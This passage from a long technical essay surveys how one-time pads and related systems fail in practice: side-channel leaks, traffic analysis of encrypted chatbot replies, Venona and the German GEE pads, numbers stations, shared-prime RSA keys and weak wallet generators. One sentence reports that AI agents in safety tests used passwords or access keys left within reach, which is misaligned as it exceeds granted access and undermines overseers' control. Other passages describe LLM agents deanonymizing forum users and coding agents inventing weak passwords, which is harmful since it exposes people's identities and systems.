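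Poudel and Rahimi (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset*, needed about 65 recordings to find a key byte from the same public collection. Perin and colleagues had tried 500 randomly chosen network designs for each setting. The number of recordings an attack needs therefore depends on both how much the chip leaks and how hard the attacker has searched for a good network. One team's failure is weak evidence about what another team could do.

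These attacks are also becoming easier to carry out. In *Robust Single-Trace Full-Key Extraction from Million-Point Traces With Cross-Implementation Transfer*, Gohr, Laus and Leander (2026) attacked elliptic-curve keys that the device had split into shares. Their neural network recovers a complete 256-bit share from one recording, where earlier attacks got only part of a share. It trained in minutes on a single graphics processor, and it still worked when they shifted a recording by up to 61% of its length.

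None of these experiments used a one-time pad, but a device that encrypts with one has to load each byte of the key and the message, and loading either can affect its power use. Because the device uses each part of the key only once, the pad would defeat attacks that need many recordings of the same key, but not attacks that need only one.

The pad would also limit the damage. Its bytes are independent, so knowing some of them does not help to work out the others, whereas Dubrova's solver could fill gaps because all 144 bytes depended on the same sixteen key bytes. If a network predicted each pad byte correctly 85% of the time, the attacker would decrypt about 85% of the message's characters and would have to guess the rest from the surrounding words, which is usually possible in ordinary English text.

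In their review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) argue that any algorithm running on hardware within an attacker's reach may leak information, however strong its mathematics. They cite a laboratory test that extracted keys from electromagnetic signals at a distance of 25 metres, though the signal weakens with distance and real surroundings add noise. They also argued that language models could not attack the mathematics of modern cryptography. The attack on HAWK disproved that claim a few months later, but their argument about hardware does not depend on it.

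An attacker may not need to measure anything. In some safety tests, AI agents have used passwords or access keys left within their reach, and a one-time pad key in a readable file would be just as exposed.

### The size and timing of encrypted chatbot replies

A chatbot usually sends its reply in pieces as the model generates it. Each piece holds one or more tokens, which are words or parts of words. The connection encrypts every piece, but the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext plus a small constant, so anyone watching the network can see the sizes of the pieces and the time between them.

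In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft tested whether this sequence reveals what the user asked about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each about 100 times to 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic, and tested them on 20 phrasings held back from training.

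The researchers scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if the classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes alone were enough for most models.

Nearly half of the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, but such conversations would be rare in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. The classifier for GPT-4o, as served by Microsoft, scored 90% in the experiment, but in the projection, when set to catch 5% of the money-laundering conversations, only 1.1% of its alarms would be genuine.

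The data can't fully support the projection that, for the 17 most exposed models, a classifier could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. Even if a classifier raised no false alarm on any of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 3,900. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, that would mean two or three false alarms per target conversation, including the targets it missed. McDonald and Bar Or call for a conservative reading because real traffic is more varied than theirs. They also say a real eavesdropper might do better, because the classifiers improved with more training data and someone who watches one user for weeks can combine many weak signals. The experiment covered only one topic, so it can't be used to estimate how often real eavesdroppers succeed.

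A one-time pad would not have helped, because it hides neither length nor timing, and a reply sent in hundreds of pieces reveals hundreds of lengths. In an earlier attack, Weiss and colleagues inferred the length of each token and recovered text by having a language model write plausible sentences that fitted those lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the attack reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%. This worked because few sensible sentences fit a given list of token lengths.

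Traffic patterns also reveal which AI system somebody is using and what kind of work it is doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models, using 60 prompts in six categories such as summarising, coding and mathematics. Their classifier identified the model with over 95% accuracy. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes 3.32 bits of information, and the sizes of the bursts in which a reply arrived supplied an estimated 3.02 of them. Given only the encrypted replies to prompts absent from its training, the classifier identified the prompt's category 67% of the time, against 17% for random guessing.

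They then recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including fixing software bugs and analysing contracts. The classifier identified the task about 85% of the time from the traffic between the agents and their model, and 67% to 78% of the time from one agent's traffic alone, depending on how the team was organised. When they trained it on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised another, accuracy fell to 52%.

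These conditions favour an attacker. The classifier had labelled examples of every possible answer and never had to recognise a model or task from outside its list. The researchers ran small models themselves and recorded the traffic before it crossed the internet. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that this kind of spying needs a recording point on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and that its answers are only probabilities.

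Providers can reduce the leak by changing what they send. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem in June 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences, while some other companies declined. Adding filler of random length to each piece lowered the classifier's score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for many models, but lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Sending equal-sized packets at a fixed rate, even when there is no text to send, gives much stronger protection but, like Shannon's "blank" messages, adds a great deal of empty traffic.

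### Working out facts from ordinary text

An adversary can also learn a secret from text that nobody encrypted. Staab and colleagues tested this with language models in *Beyond Memorization*, and later researchers have reused their method. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), for example, the model gets a set of one Reddit user's public comments, reasons through the clues step by step, and gives its three best guesses at a personal attribute.

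Newer experiments also identify the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, and that the main change is the lower cost.

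They also ran the search on a larger scale, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At a threshold where 99% of its guesses were correct, the system found 45% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. A separate test matched Reddit users' comments across different film forums. With 90% of guesses correct, it identified 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

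The people in the Hacker News tests were probably easier to find than most, since they had published the link themselves. The large search also assumed that every person had an account among the candidates. In practice many would not, so any guess about them would be wrong. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, though they could not confirm them all.

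Writing style, like content, can help identify who wrote a text. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave a language model statistics about writing style and found that it could often identify who wrote a news article. They also used the model's reasoning to rewrite articles so that their writers were harder to identify.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the author of unpublished drafts and of work from her school days. According to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), a friend got the same answer on another computer. Others had less consistent results. One commenter on *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had four successes and four failures, and thought Claude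 had recognised the topic rather than the style when it succeeded. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* found that the later Opus 4.8 was reluctant to guess and then did not include the right name in its first twenty guesses, though it had succeeded on another text. These were informal trials by people who publish a lot under their own names, so they give little idea of the risk to anyone else.

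A one-time pad would hide a text from an eavesdropper, but not from its intended readers. Anyone can read forum posts, and a chatbot has to receive the user's words in readable form to answer them.

### A sharper prior

An adversary can also use public text to better estimate what an encrypted message says before intercepting it. Suppose a company is choosing between Lyon, Porto, Ghent and Leipzig for a new factory, and sends its choice to a partner under a one-time pad, with filler to make every message the same length. A casual observer considers the four cities equally likely. An AI model that has read the company's job adverts and the local planning records gives Porto a probability of 85% and each of the others 5%.

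The observer and the model then both intercept the ciphertext. As with the order to attack or retreat, it changes neither estimate, so the observer's uncertainty stays at 2 bits and the model's at about 0.85 bits.

Now suppose the company leaves out the filler, and the intercepted message has five letters. Only Porto and Ghent fit.

| City | Observer, length hidden | AI model, length hidden | Observer, five letters seen | AI model, five letters seen |
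|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Porto | 25% | 85% | 50% | 94% |
| Ghent | 25% | 5% | 50% | 6% |
| Leipzig | 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The leak leaves the observer with equally likely answers, while the model can identify the answer with near certainty. A small leak is therefore more dangerous when the adversary already has a good idea of the answer. Such prior knowledge also let Weiss and colleagues reconstruct sentences from word lengths.

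A sharp prior can also be wrong. If the company had chosen Ghent, the model would assign 85% probability to the wrong city, and intercepting the encrypted message would not correct the error.

The company can weaken the model's prior by publishing less or making its choice less predictable. If it chose the city at random, no amount of reading could raise anyone's estimate above 25%. Random keys and passwords have this protection because no context helps anyone guess them, but plans, opinions and identities leave traces elsewhere.

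## Historical cases of one-time pads that failed and one-time pads that held

Governments relied on one-time pads for diplomatic telegrams and messages to spies for much of the twentieth century. Some of the agencies that attacked those pads have since declassified their records, which show what mistakes the users made and how much damage the mistakes did. The attackers had pencils and punched-card machines, far less than the unlimited computing power that the security proofs allow an adversary, and they still read thousands of messages.

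A paper pad is a stack of sheets printed with random digits. The clerk replaces each word or phrase with a group of digits from a codebook, then adds the digits on the next unused sheet, dropping any carry, so that 7 and 5 make 2. The receiver subtracts the same digits and looks up the result. The German Foreign Office adopted pads by 1923, according to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on the history of ciphers. Only two copies of each sheet existed, and the clerks at both ends had to destroy theirs after use.

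### The Soviet pages printed twice

During the Second World War, Soviet diplomats and spies abroad encrypted messages with a codebook and one-time pads. Early in 1942 the Soviet centre that made the pads printed some pages twice, about 35,000 of them according to NSA's *VENONA An Overview*. The reason isn't publicly known, but Hatch (2022) suggests in *Venona* that it was the pressure of war as German armies approached Moscow. The Soviets spread the duplicates among different users, so no clerk could see that someone else had the same page. The clerks used each page once, as they were supposed to, but the duplicates meant that some pages were used for more than one message.

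In February 1943 Gene Grabeel began sorting stored Soviet telegrams at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia, for the project later named Venona. That October Richard Hallock found signs of reused key in the telegrams about trade. A year later Genevieve Feinstein worked out that each KGB message contained an unencrypted group of digits from its pad page. If two messages had the same group in the same place, they had been encrypted with the same page.

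Even after finding a shared page, the analysts at Arlington Hall could not read the messages, because they did not have the KGB's codebook. By the summer of 1946 they had recovered about 2,000 code groups, half of them doubtful, and knew the meaning of about 20. The linguist Meredith Gardner then noticed a passage that seemed to spell out English in Russian letters, in the fragments "D F NSW NOTWI WO". He guessed that it read "Defense will not win wars". In two weeks that November he assigned meanings to 86 more groups and got 82 of them right, as NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough* recounts. In December he read part of a message from 1944 that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The team eventually worked out more than 8,400 of the codebook's 10,000 groups without seeing a copy.

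Robert Benson and Cecil Phillips, one of the original analysts, counted the results in an internal history, NSA's *Venona*. These are their figures for KGB messages from New York to Moscow:

| Year | Messages sent (mostly estimates) | Messages matched with another on the same key | Messages read, at least in part | Share of those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 1,277 | Very few | 23 | 1.8% |
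| 1943 | 1,356 | 479 | 205 | 15% |
| 1944 | 860 | 601 | 418 | 49% |
| 1945 | 1,199 | 87 | 51 | 4% |

Over the four years, the analysts read about 15% of the messages. From 1939 to 1941 they read one of more than a thousand messages. On the Washington line they read 36 of the 2,338 messages sent in 1945 and none from earlier years. The former British intelligence officer Peter Wright wrote that less than 1% of Venona traffic was ever read, which Benson and Phillips call seriously misleading for the American lines. They also warn that any percentage depends on what one counts. The telegraph companies' numbers don't correspond exactly to KGB messages, and it is unclear whether to include messages that no analyst could have matched.

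The success rate rose and fell with the number of duplicated pages in use. Analysts could not read every matched message, and in 1944 they failed on 183 of 601. The published translations mark some gaps as "unrecovered", where more text might have helped, and others as "unrecoverable". NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), a short public account by Benson, explains that the unrecoverable passages are those the Soviet mistake did not affect. The same clerks produced them using the same system as the passages next to them, and the same analysts had decades to work on them. This comparison is better evidence that single-use pages held than the absence of reported breaks.

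The work was slow. In 1946 Gardner was reading messages from 1944. The messages of 1942 and 1943 used an older codebook, and analysts didn't break into them until 1953 and 1954. They didn't recognise until then that a half-burned book, which the Soviet consulate in Petsamo in Finland had failed to destroy in 1941, was a copy of that codebook. The project ran until October 1980 and translated about 3,000 messages, 39 of them for the first time in its last two years.

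The KGB learned early that Americans were studying its telegrams. Elizabeth Bentley, one of its agents, told the FBI that the KGB had picked up some information about the work in 1944. From 1949 to 1951, Kim Philby, a KGB agent in British intelligence, received summaries of the translations. But the Americans already had the telegrams on file, so the KGB could not protect them by changing its procedures.

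### Separating two messages by guessing words

As the section on the proof explained, an analyst can separate two messages that share a key by guessing a word in one and checking what it implies about the other. A pair of German telegrams shows this with real numbers. In July 1943 the German embassy in Tokyo used the same pad sheet for a telegram to Berlin and one to Nanking. An NSA journal article, *The GEE System-I*, with an introduction by Tiltman, prints the part that American analysts solved:

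| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext to Berlin | 73578 | 19771 | 78665 | 40318 | 25021 |
| Ciphertext to Nanking | 92764 | 77750 | 23383 | 04064 | 42364 |

The analysts already had the German codebook. Its most common group was 00007, which meant "full stop, new paragraph". Suppose an analyst tries this group at position 4 of the Nanking telegram. Subtracting 00007 from 04064, digit by digit and without borrowing, gives a key of 04067. Subtracting that key from the Berlin group, 40318, gives 46351, which the codebook lists as "air mail".

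The same guess at position 5 of the Berlin telegram gives a key of 25024, which turns the Nanking group into 27340, the group clerks used to fill up the end of a message. Filler makes sense after a full stop, so the two guesses support each other. The analyst might next guess that the Berlin telegram mentions Nanking, whose code group is 52681. At position 2 this gives a key of 67190, which turns the Nanking telegram's group into 10660, meaning "Berlin". With the remaining groups filled in, one telegram reads "Embassy Nanking informed air mail" and the other "Have notified Berlin".

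A wrong guess can also produce a real word. The codebook gave meanings to about 57,500 of the 100,000 possible five-digit groups, so a wrong key turns the other ciphertext group into a listed one more than half the time. Five wrong keys in a row would all produce listed groups about 6% of the time, but the five words would hardly ever make a sentence, so a longer overlap gives more confidence in a guess. Gardner and his colleagues worked without a codebook and relied on how often each group occurred and where.

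### The German pads that a machine printed

The two Tokyo telegrams were an exception, because the German Foreign Office normally used each sheet once. The analysts got nothing of value from the few cases of reuse. The system, which the Americans called GEE, failed because its keys were not random. It was the busiest German diplomatic system of the war, and its users thought it was the safest. Each sheet held 48 groups of five digits and was perforated so that the clerk could tear it out and destroy it. The British codebreaker John Tiltman saw captured pads with as many as eight signatures on the back, certifying that the printers had followed the security rules.

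The digits came from a frame of 48 numbering units, similar to the devices that stamp serial numbers. Each unit had five wheels with ten digits on each, and the wheels moved after every sheet. In an ordinary counter, most wheels stand still most of the time. In the German design, the leftmost wheel always moved, and each of the others moved unless a particular digit on a wheel to its left held it back.

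Waggoner and Jacke's *The GEE System* quotes a 1928 study of the machine by Schauffler, a Foreign Office cryptographer. Schauffler calculated that the frame could print 10<sup>240</sup> different sheets, whereas a version of Enigma had only about 24 billion keys. He also calculated that the machine would repeat itself after 100,000 sheets, but this did not trouble him.

The number of possible sheets didn't matter, because each sheet determined the next. A single setting of the 240 wheels fixed the following 100,000 sheets, so 240 starting digits produced 24 million digits of key. Morehouse's tape loops had the same flaw. An analyst who knew the wheels and their setting needed less than 17 bits of information to identify any one sheet, whereas a sheet of truly random digits has nearly 800 bits of entropy. The printed sheets also showed a pattern, because one wheel in every unit returned to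 the same digit after ten steps. Two sheets printed ten apart therefore had at least 48 digits in common, where chance would give about 24.

The Americans had evidence of this in 1940 but missed it. That July they found some 3,600 unused key sheets in the trunk of Emil Wolff, an employee of the chemical company I.G. Farben, on a Japanese ship passing through the Panama Canal. They photographed the sheets and counted how often five-digit groups repeated. The count matched what chance would produce, so they judged the key random and gave up. The pattern was in single digits at particular positions, so counting whole groups did not reveal it.

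Research resumed in September 1943. In November 1944 the analysts finished an index of about 380,000 groups of key, noticed that some digits bunched together, and from this reconstructed the machine. After that they could read messages whose sheets the Germans had used only once. They guessed a few words of a message to recover part of its sheet, used that part to find where the sheet belonged in the machine's sequence, and worked out the rest from the machine's rules. According to the Army Security Agency, the Americans read GEE only in the last six months of the war. Their stations had intercepted nearly 358,000 sheets' worth of messages since 1934, and they read about 14,000 sheets' worth, or 4%, concentrating on traffic between Berlin and Tokyo.

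Campaigne (1954), in *GEE*, a review for the NSA, blamed the delay on the belief that the system was a true one-time pad, which discouraged anyone from attacking it. He advised analysts to quickly make every count they could think of. Computers now do this with little effort, and an AI model can also suggest new counts, so a pad with hidden structure is less likely to escape notice than it was in 1940. But a key can pass such tests without being random. The 1940 test was correct but limited, and a user can be sure of a pad only by knowing how it was generated.

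### The Cuban messages without a 9

Since at least the 1960s, hobbyists have listened to "numbers stations", shortwave stations that broadcast groups of digits, spoken or in Morse code, to spies abroad. Anyone can receive the signal, so nobody can tell who it is for. The stations keep a fixed schedule and send random digits when they have no message, which puts Shannon's idea of a "blank" message into practice.

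In 2007 the computer scientist Matt Blaze noticed that some messages from a powerful Cuban station contained no 9s. Others had noticed this too, and it had apparently started around 2005. Blaze's *A Cryptologic Mystery* links to an October 2008 recording of three messages, in which the first has no 9s and the other two have all ten digits. About one in 10<sup>23</sup> random 500-digit messages would have no 9s.

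Blaze concluded that the messages without 9s were most likely filler from a faulty generator. The missing digit supports this, because adding even a key with no 9s to a real message would produce some, since 8 and 1 make 9. Only digits sent straight from the generator would lack them entirely. If Blaze was right, anyone who wrote down the broadcasts could tell the real messages from the filler for almost ten years. The content of the real messages stayed hidden, provided that the fault did not extend to the keys.

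A memoir by Peter Strzok, a former FBI agent, may describe a consequence of the fault. Strzok investigated a Russian couple who lived in Massachusetts under false Canadian identities and received coded shortwave messages, some of them relayed by the Cuban station. The FBI could tell which of the weekly broadcasts were empty, and the empty ones coincided exactly with the couple's travels. This helped confirm that the messages were meant for them, and the FBI arrested them in 2010. Strzok does not explain how the FBI recognised the empty broadcasts. Blaze suspects that it used the missing 9s, but has no confirmation.

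### The Washington–Moscow link

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals. The line began working in August 1963 and carried text between teleprinters. Norwegian-made machines encrypted the text with one-time tapes, the successors of Vernam's paper tape.

Under the memorandum of June 1963, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, each country made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered copies to the other through its embassy. The secrecy of a country's messages therefore depended on its own random generator, not the other's. One-time tape also let both countries avoid revealing their best ciphers to each other, because the method was public knowledge and the machine contained no secrets.

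Makers of one-time tapes typically recorded random characters from a source such as electrical noise and made one copy, according to Crypto Museum's *OTT*. The rolls for the Moscow line had a stamp across the side of the wound paper. Anyone who unrolled a tape to copy it could not rewind it with exactly the same tension, so the stamp would no longer line up, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2024).

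The line used one-time tapes until a computerised system replaced them in the early 1980s. No account of anyone reading its traffic has come to light in over 60 years. The method suited the line unusually well because it had two fixed terminals with trained staff, embassies to receive the tapes, and little traffic. Even so, the proof covers only the ciphertext, and Crypto Museum notes that some one-time tape machines gave off electrical signals that an eavesdropper could exploit.

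### Agents' pads

An agent's pad can be a few small sheets of paper, and the agent needs only a pencil and an ordinary shortwave radio to use it. Counterintelligence services have usually obtained such pads by searching homes. In 1962 the KGB arrested Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel, for espionage and searched his Moscow flat. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, it found one-time pads, instructions for decrypting radio messages, a shortwave radio and a small camera in a hidden compartment of his desk.

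Whoever seizes an agent's pad can decrypt recorded broadcasts that used any pages still in it, and can read new ones until headquarters learns of the arrest. If the agent and headquarters have both destroyed their copies of the used pages, nobody can recover the earlier messages. Destroying used pages therefore matters as much as keeping the pad secret.

The pad itself is also evidence of spying. *Cuban Agent Communications* (Rijmenants, 2010) describes espionage cases in which messages from numbers stations left physical evidence that helped convict the agents. The police needed only the paper or computer files that the agents had failed to destroy, not a weakness in the cipher.

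### The missing part of the record

The known cases do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many pads there were or how many failed. An agency that breaks a pad has good reason to keep quiet, so that the other side keeps using it. The NSA published its first Venona translations in July 1995, 52 years after the project began. Benson (1995) recalls offering to write a history in about 1981, a year after the project closed, and being refused because the subject was too sensitive.

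GEE became known even later. In June 2000 the cryptographer Steven Bellovin, who later traced the pad's early history, asked a mailing list about a report that the NSA had broken the German system and a Chinese one-time pad in the Korean War. He had never heard of GEE (Bellovin 2000, *More one-time pads cracked?*). The NSA released its journal articles on the German system starting in 2008, more than 60 years after the events. If a government broke another country's pads in the 1980s, the records may well still be secret.

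The accounts agencies publish can be unreliable. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, an essay on the Venona literature, criticizes the accounts for contradicting one another and leaving the methods obscure. Most of the Venona figures come from the agency that did the work, and outsiders can check the translations but not the count of unread messages.

Successful pads are even harder to count, because codebreakers have little to write about a message that nobody read. Few governments have even admitted to running numbers stations. HFUnderground's *Spy Numbers Stations*, a page by radio hobbyists, lists confirmations from only three official bodies, in the Czech Republic, Poland and Sweden. Some pads must have defeated the codebreakers, though. Tiltman recalled that for about two years after the war, whenever he told senior officials that his team was making little progress on other traffic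 because of one-time pads, he sensed that they suspected the team of not really trying. They had learned from GEE that a one-time pad could be broken.

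## Audits of modern systems against the conditions of the proofs

Most modern systems don't try to meet the conditions of the proofs, as the governments that issued one-time pads did. Those that use secret sharing usually combine it with an ordinary cipher. The table compares seven kinds of system with what the proofs require. DNSSEC uses digital signatures to protect the internet's address book from forgery. Prio is a method for collecting statistics from many phones or browsers without letting any one server see an individual answer.

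| System | Key length | Randomness | Single use | Who holds the key or shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proofs' conditions | As long as the data | Uniform, independent of the data | Never reused | The adversary has no part of the key, or fewer than k shares |
| Web traffic | 128 or 256 bits for a whole connection | Stretched from a short seed | Key stream never repeats if the software counts correctly | Browser and website |
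| Messaging apps such as Signal | 256 bits per message, derived from earlier keys | Stretched from a short seed | New key for each message | The phones in the conversation |
| Disk encryption | 128 or 256 bits for the whole disk | Stretched from a short seed | Same key for years | The device, often behind a password |
| Secrets managers that split a master key | Shares as long as the master key, data under a 256-bit key | Stretched from a short seed | One key for many stored secrets | Often five employees, any three of whom can rebuild it |
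| DNSSEC root key | 2,048-bit RSA key, which signs and hides nothing | Generator inside the signing device | Same key for years | Guarded signing devices, with seven volunteers holding shares of a backup key |
| Prio | Shares as long as the data, but often compressed to a seed | Stretched from a short seed | New shares for each answer | Two or more servers under separate organisations |
| QKD links that feed AES | Usually 256 bits, replaced often | Physical | One key for a large amount of data | Both ends and any relay stations |

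None of the seven systems meets every condition. Prio comes closest, because a share can be as long as the answer it hides. But a phone often replaces one share with a short seed to send less data, and it sends all the shares over ordinary encrypted connections, which an eavesdropper could record and later break.

Most entries in the randomness column are the same because computers rarely generate long random strings directly. The operating system collects a few hundred bits of physical noise, and a cipher expands them into as many bits as programs request. This is fine for a 256-bit key. But a gigabyte pad made this way has only a few hundred bits of entropy, or little more, so it is no better in principle than Morehouse's tape loops.

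### Perfect shares of an AES key

Suppose a law firm encrypts a one-gigabyte archive with AES-256 and splits the key among five partners, any three of whom can rebuild it. Two partners' shares reveal nothing about the key, but the encrypted archive is long enough to determine it. If an AI model found a practical shortcut in AES, a thief who copied the archive could decrypt it without any of the shares.

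If any link in a chain of protections is only computationally secure, the whole chain is too, whatever theorems apply to the other links. The splitting still stops a dishonest partner or the theft of one laptop from exposing the archive, but it doesn't protect against a failure of AES.

Secrets managers, which store a company's passwords and access keys, have the same structure. According to documentation on pkg.go.dev, code taken from Vault, a widely used secrets manager, applies Shamir's scheme one byte at a time in the field of 256 elements. The shares protect Vault's master key, and AES protects the passwords.

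In 2023 Privy, which makes software for cryptocurrency wallets, hired the security firm Cure53 to review its secret-sharing library. In *Audit-Report Privy.io Shamir Secret Sharing 02.2023*, Heiderich and Conde (2023) listed a uniformly random secret among the conditions for the library's security, and advised anyone whose data is not uniformly random to encrypt it and split the encryption key. Shamir's proof does not require a uniformly random secret, because it holds whatever the adversary believes about the secret beforehand. Following the advice for a short document replaces perfect secrecy with secrecy that depends on the cipher.

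The advice makes sense for large files, where sharing the data directly takes five times the storage. It also limits the harm from faulty software. A fault that lets an adversary rule out a few values for each byte does little harm to a random key but much more to a text that the adversary can partly guess.

As with Shamir's cheque-signing key, splitting the DNSSEC root key or a Bitcoin key itself into shares would not protect it from an unbounded adversary. The adversary could search for a private key that matches the public key or the address on the blockchain.

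### RSA keys that share a prime

Systems that depend on a short key still need it to be random, and researchers have tested on a large scale whether RSA keys are. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. For a 1,024-bit key there are more than 10<sup>150</sup> possible primes, so two devices that choose at random will almost certainly never pick the same one.

If two RSA keys share a prime, both fail at once, as *An Efficient All-to-All GCD Algorithm for Low Entropy RSA Key Factorization* (2024) explains. For example, Euclid's algorithm can find the largest common factor of two tiny keys, 187 and 253, by repeated subtraction. Subtracting 187 from 253 leaves 66, subtracting 66 twice from 187 leaves 55, and subtracting 55 from 66 leaves 11, which divides 55 exactly. The shared prime is 11, and dividing each key by it gives the other two primes, 17 and 23. The method remains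 easy with numbers hundreds of digits long, although factoring either number alone would be impractical. Attackers don't know which keys share a prime, so they must compare all of them, and efficient algorithms can do this for tens of millions of keys together.

*Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest survey up to that time of servers using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and SSH, the protocol for remote logins. The researchers found that 0.75% of TLS certificates shared keys because the devices had too little entropy when they generated them, and suspected that another 1.70% came from the same faulty software. Almost all the weak keys belonged to routers, firewalls and similar devices, according to *New research*, a post about the study on the blog of Princeton's CITP. A router that generates its key when first switched on has had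 little chance to collect noise, and thousands of identical routers may start from nearly the same state. Only one of the keys the researchers could factor had been signed by a trusted certificate authority, and it had expired.

The problem also affected official identity documents. *Anomalous keys in Tor relays* (2017) describes a study of more than two million 1,024-bit keys from Taiwan's national certificate system. Researchers broke 184 of them, 103 because they shared primes and 81 with a method that recovers a full prime when an attacker can guess part of it.

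Hastings, Fried and Heninger followed up on the first scans four years later in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*. By then dozens of vendors had received warnings, and Linux developers had closed a gap in how the system collected entropy at startup. Hastings and her co-authors still factored 313,000 of 81 million keys, according to *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*. Many device owners had never installed a fix, and newer devices from some companies had the same fault.

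Later figures show fewer weak keys. For *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices*, the security ratings company Bitsight took a random sample of 10 million RSA keys for each year from 2015. The number that shared a prime with another key in the sample fell from over 20,000 (0.2%) in 2015 to just over 1,200 (0.012%) in 2021. Samples understate the problem, since a weak key goes unnoticed if its partner is outside the sample, but this applies to every year and can't explain the decline. Most of the remaining weak keys came from old devices that earlier studies had already reported.

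### Wallets with guessable keys

In July 2026 the security firm Coinspect disclosed that thieves were emptying cryptocurrency wallets whose software had used a weak random generator. A wallet's recovery phrase, usually 12 or 24 words, controls all the money in it. On 27 May one attacker took about $3.1 million from 431 wallets (The Hacker News, 2026). Coinspect later traced the fault to CryptoJS, a JavaScript cryptography library, and found five wallet apps that had used it. Coinspect put the thefts at $5.7 million or more (The Hacker News, *CryptoJS Weak RNG Behind $5.7 Million in Drains*, 2026).

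A 12-word wallet recovery phrase should have 128 bits of entropy, and a 24-word phrase 256 bits. *CVE-2026-71851*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, estimates that when programs requested those amounts from CryptoJS, the result was one of about 2<sup>39</sup> or 2<sup>47</sup> possible values, respectively. A computer that tests a million phrases a second would finish the smaller set in about six days. The attacker can check each guess by computing the wallet's address and looking for it on the blockchain.

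The phrases looked random, and their owners could not have noticed anything wrong. A one-time pad from the same generator would have looked equally random but hidden almost nothing. By Shannon's estimate, if there are only 2<sup>47</sup> possible pads, a message has only one sensible reading after about 20 letters.

Other wallets have failed in the same way. The Hacker News lists a flaw in a command-line tool that led to thefts of millions of dollars in 2023, another in the Trust Wallet browser extension that let attackers crack a wallet in under a day, and a third that affected wallets made between 2011 and 2015. Updating the software doesn't fix an old phrase, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before someone steals it.

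A much simpler mistake affected two pre-release versions of an elliptic-curve library by the RustCrypto project. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22698*, the program requested 32 random bits instead of 256 because of a mix-up between bits and bytes (256 bits is 32 bytes). That left about four billion possible values, which an ordinary computer can search quickly.

AI models can find this kind of fault by reading source code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* reports that Claude found that a JavaScript signing library took its starting values from a generator unsuitable for cryptography, which could let an attacker work out the signing key.

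### Passwords and numbers from language models

AI models have also become a source of weak secrets, because people ask chatbots for passwords and coding agents choose passwords while setting up software. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and picks one, and those probabilities are far from equal.

The security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports that the model produced only 30 different passwords and gave one of them 18 times. Popular strength meters rated a typical one at around 100 bits of entropy. Irregular estimated about 27 bits, based on how unevenly the model chose the character at each position. A random 16-character password from the same character set would have 98 bits. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the model's token probabilities gave about 20 bits for a password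 that would have had 120 if it were random.

Even the 27-bit estimate is too high, because an average over all passwords hides how common the most frequent one is. An attacker who tried that password first would succeed 36% of the time. The estimate also adds up the entropy of each character separately, which ignores how well each character predicts the next. Fifty samples from one model under one set of conditions can't give a precise figure, but they are enough to show that the strength meters were wrong. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, to the maximum Anthropic allows did not help, as the most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

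A coding agent can get a strong password by running one standard command. Irregular found that several agents often made up the password themselves instead, and that small changes in the wording of the request affected this. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran the command when asked to "generate" a password, but not when asked to "suggest" one. Searches of public code on GitHub found dozens of files with character patterns typical of these models. An attacker who suspects that a particular model wrote a company's software could try that model's likely passwords first.

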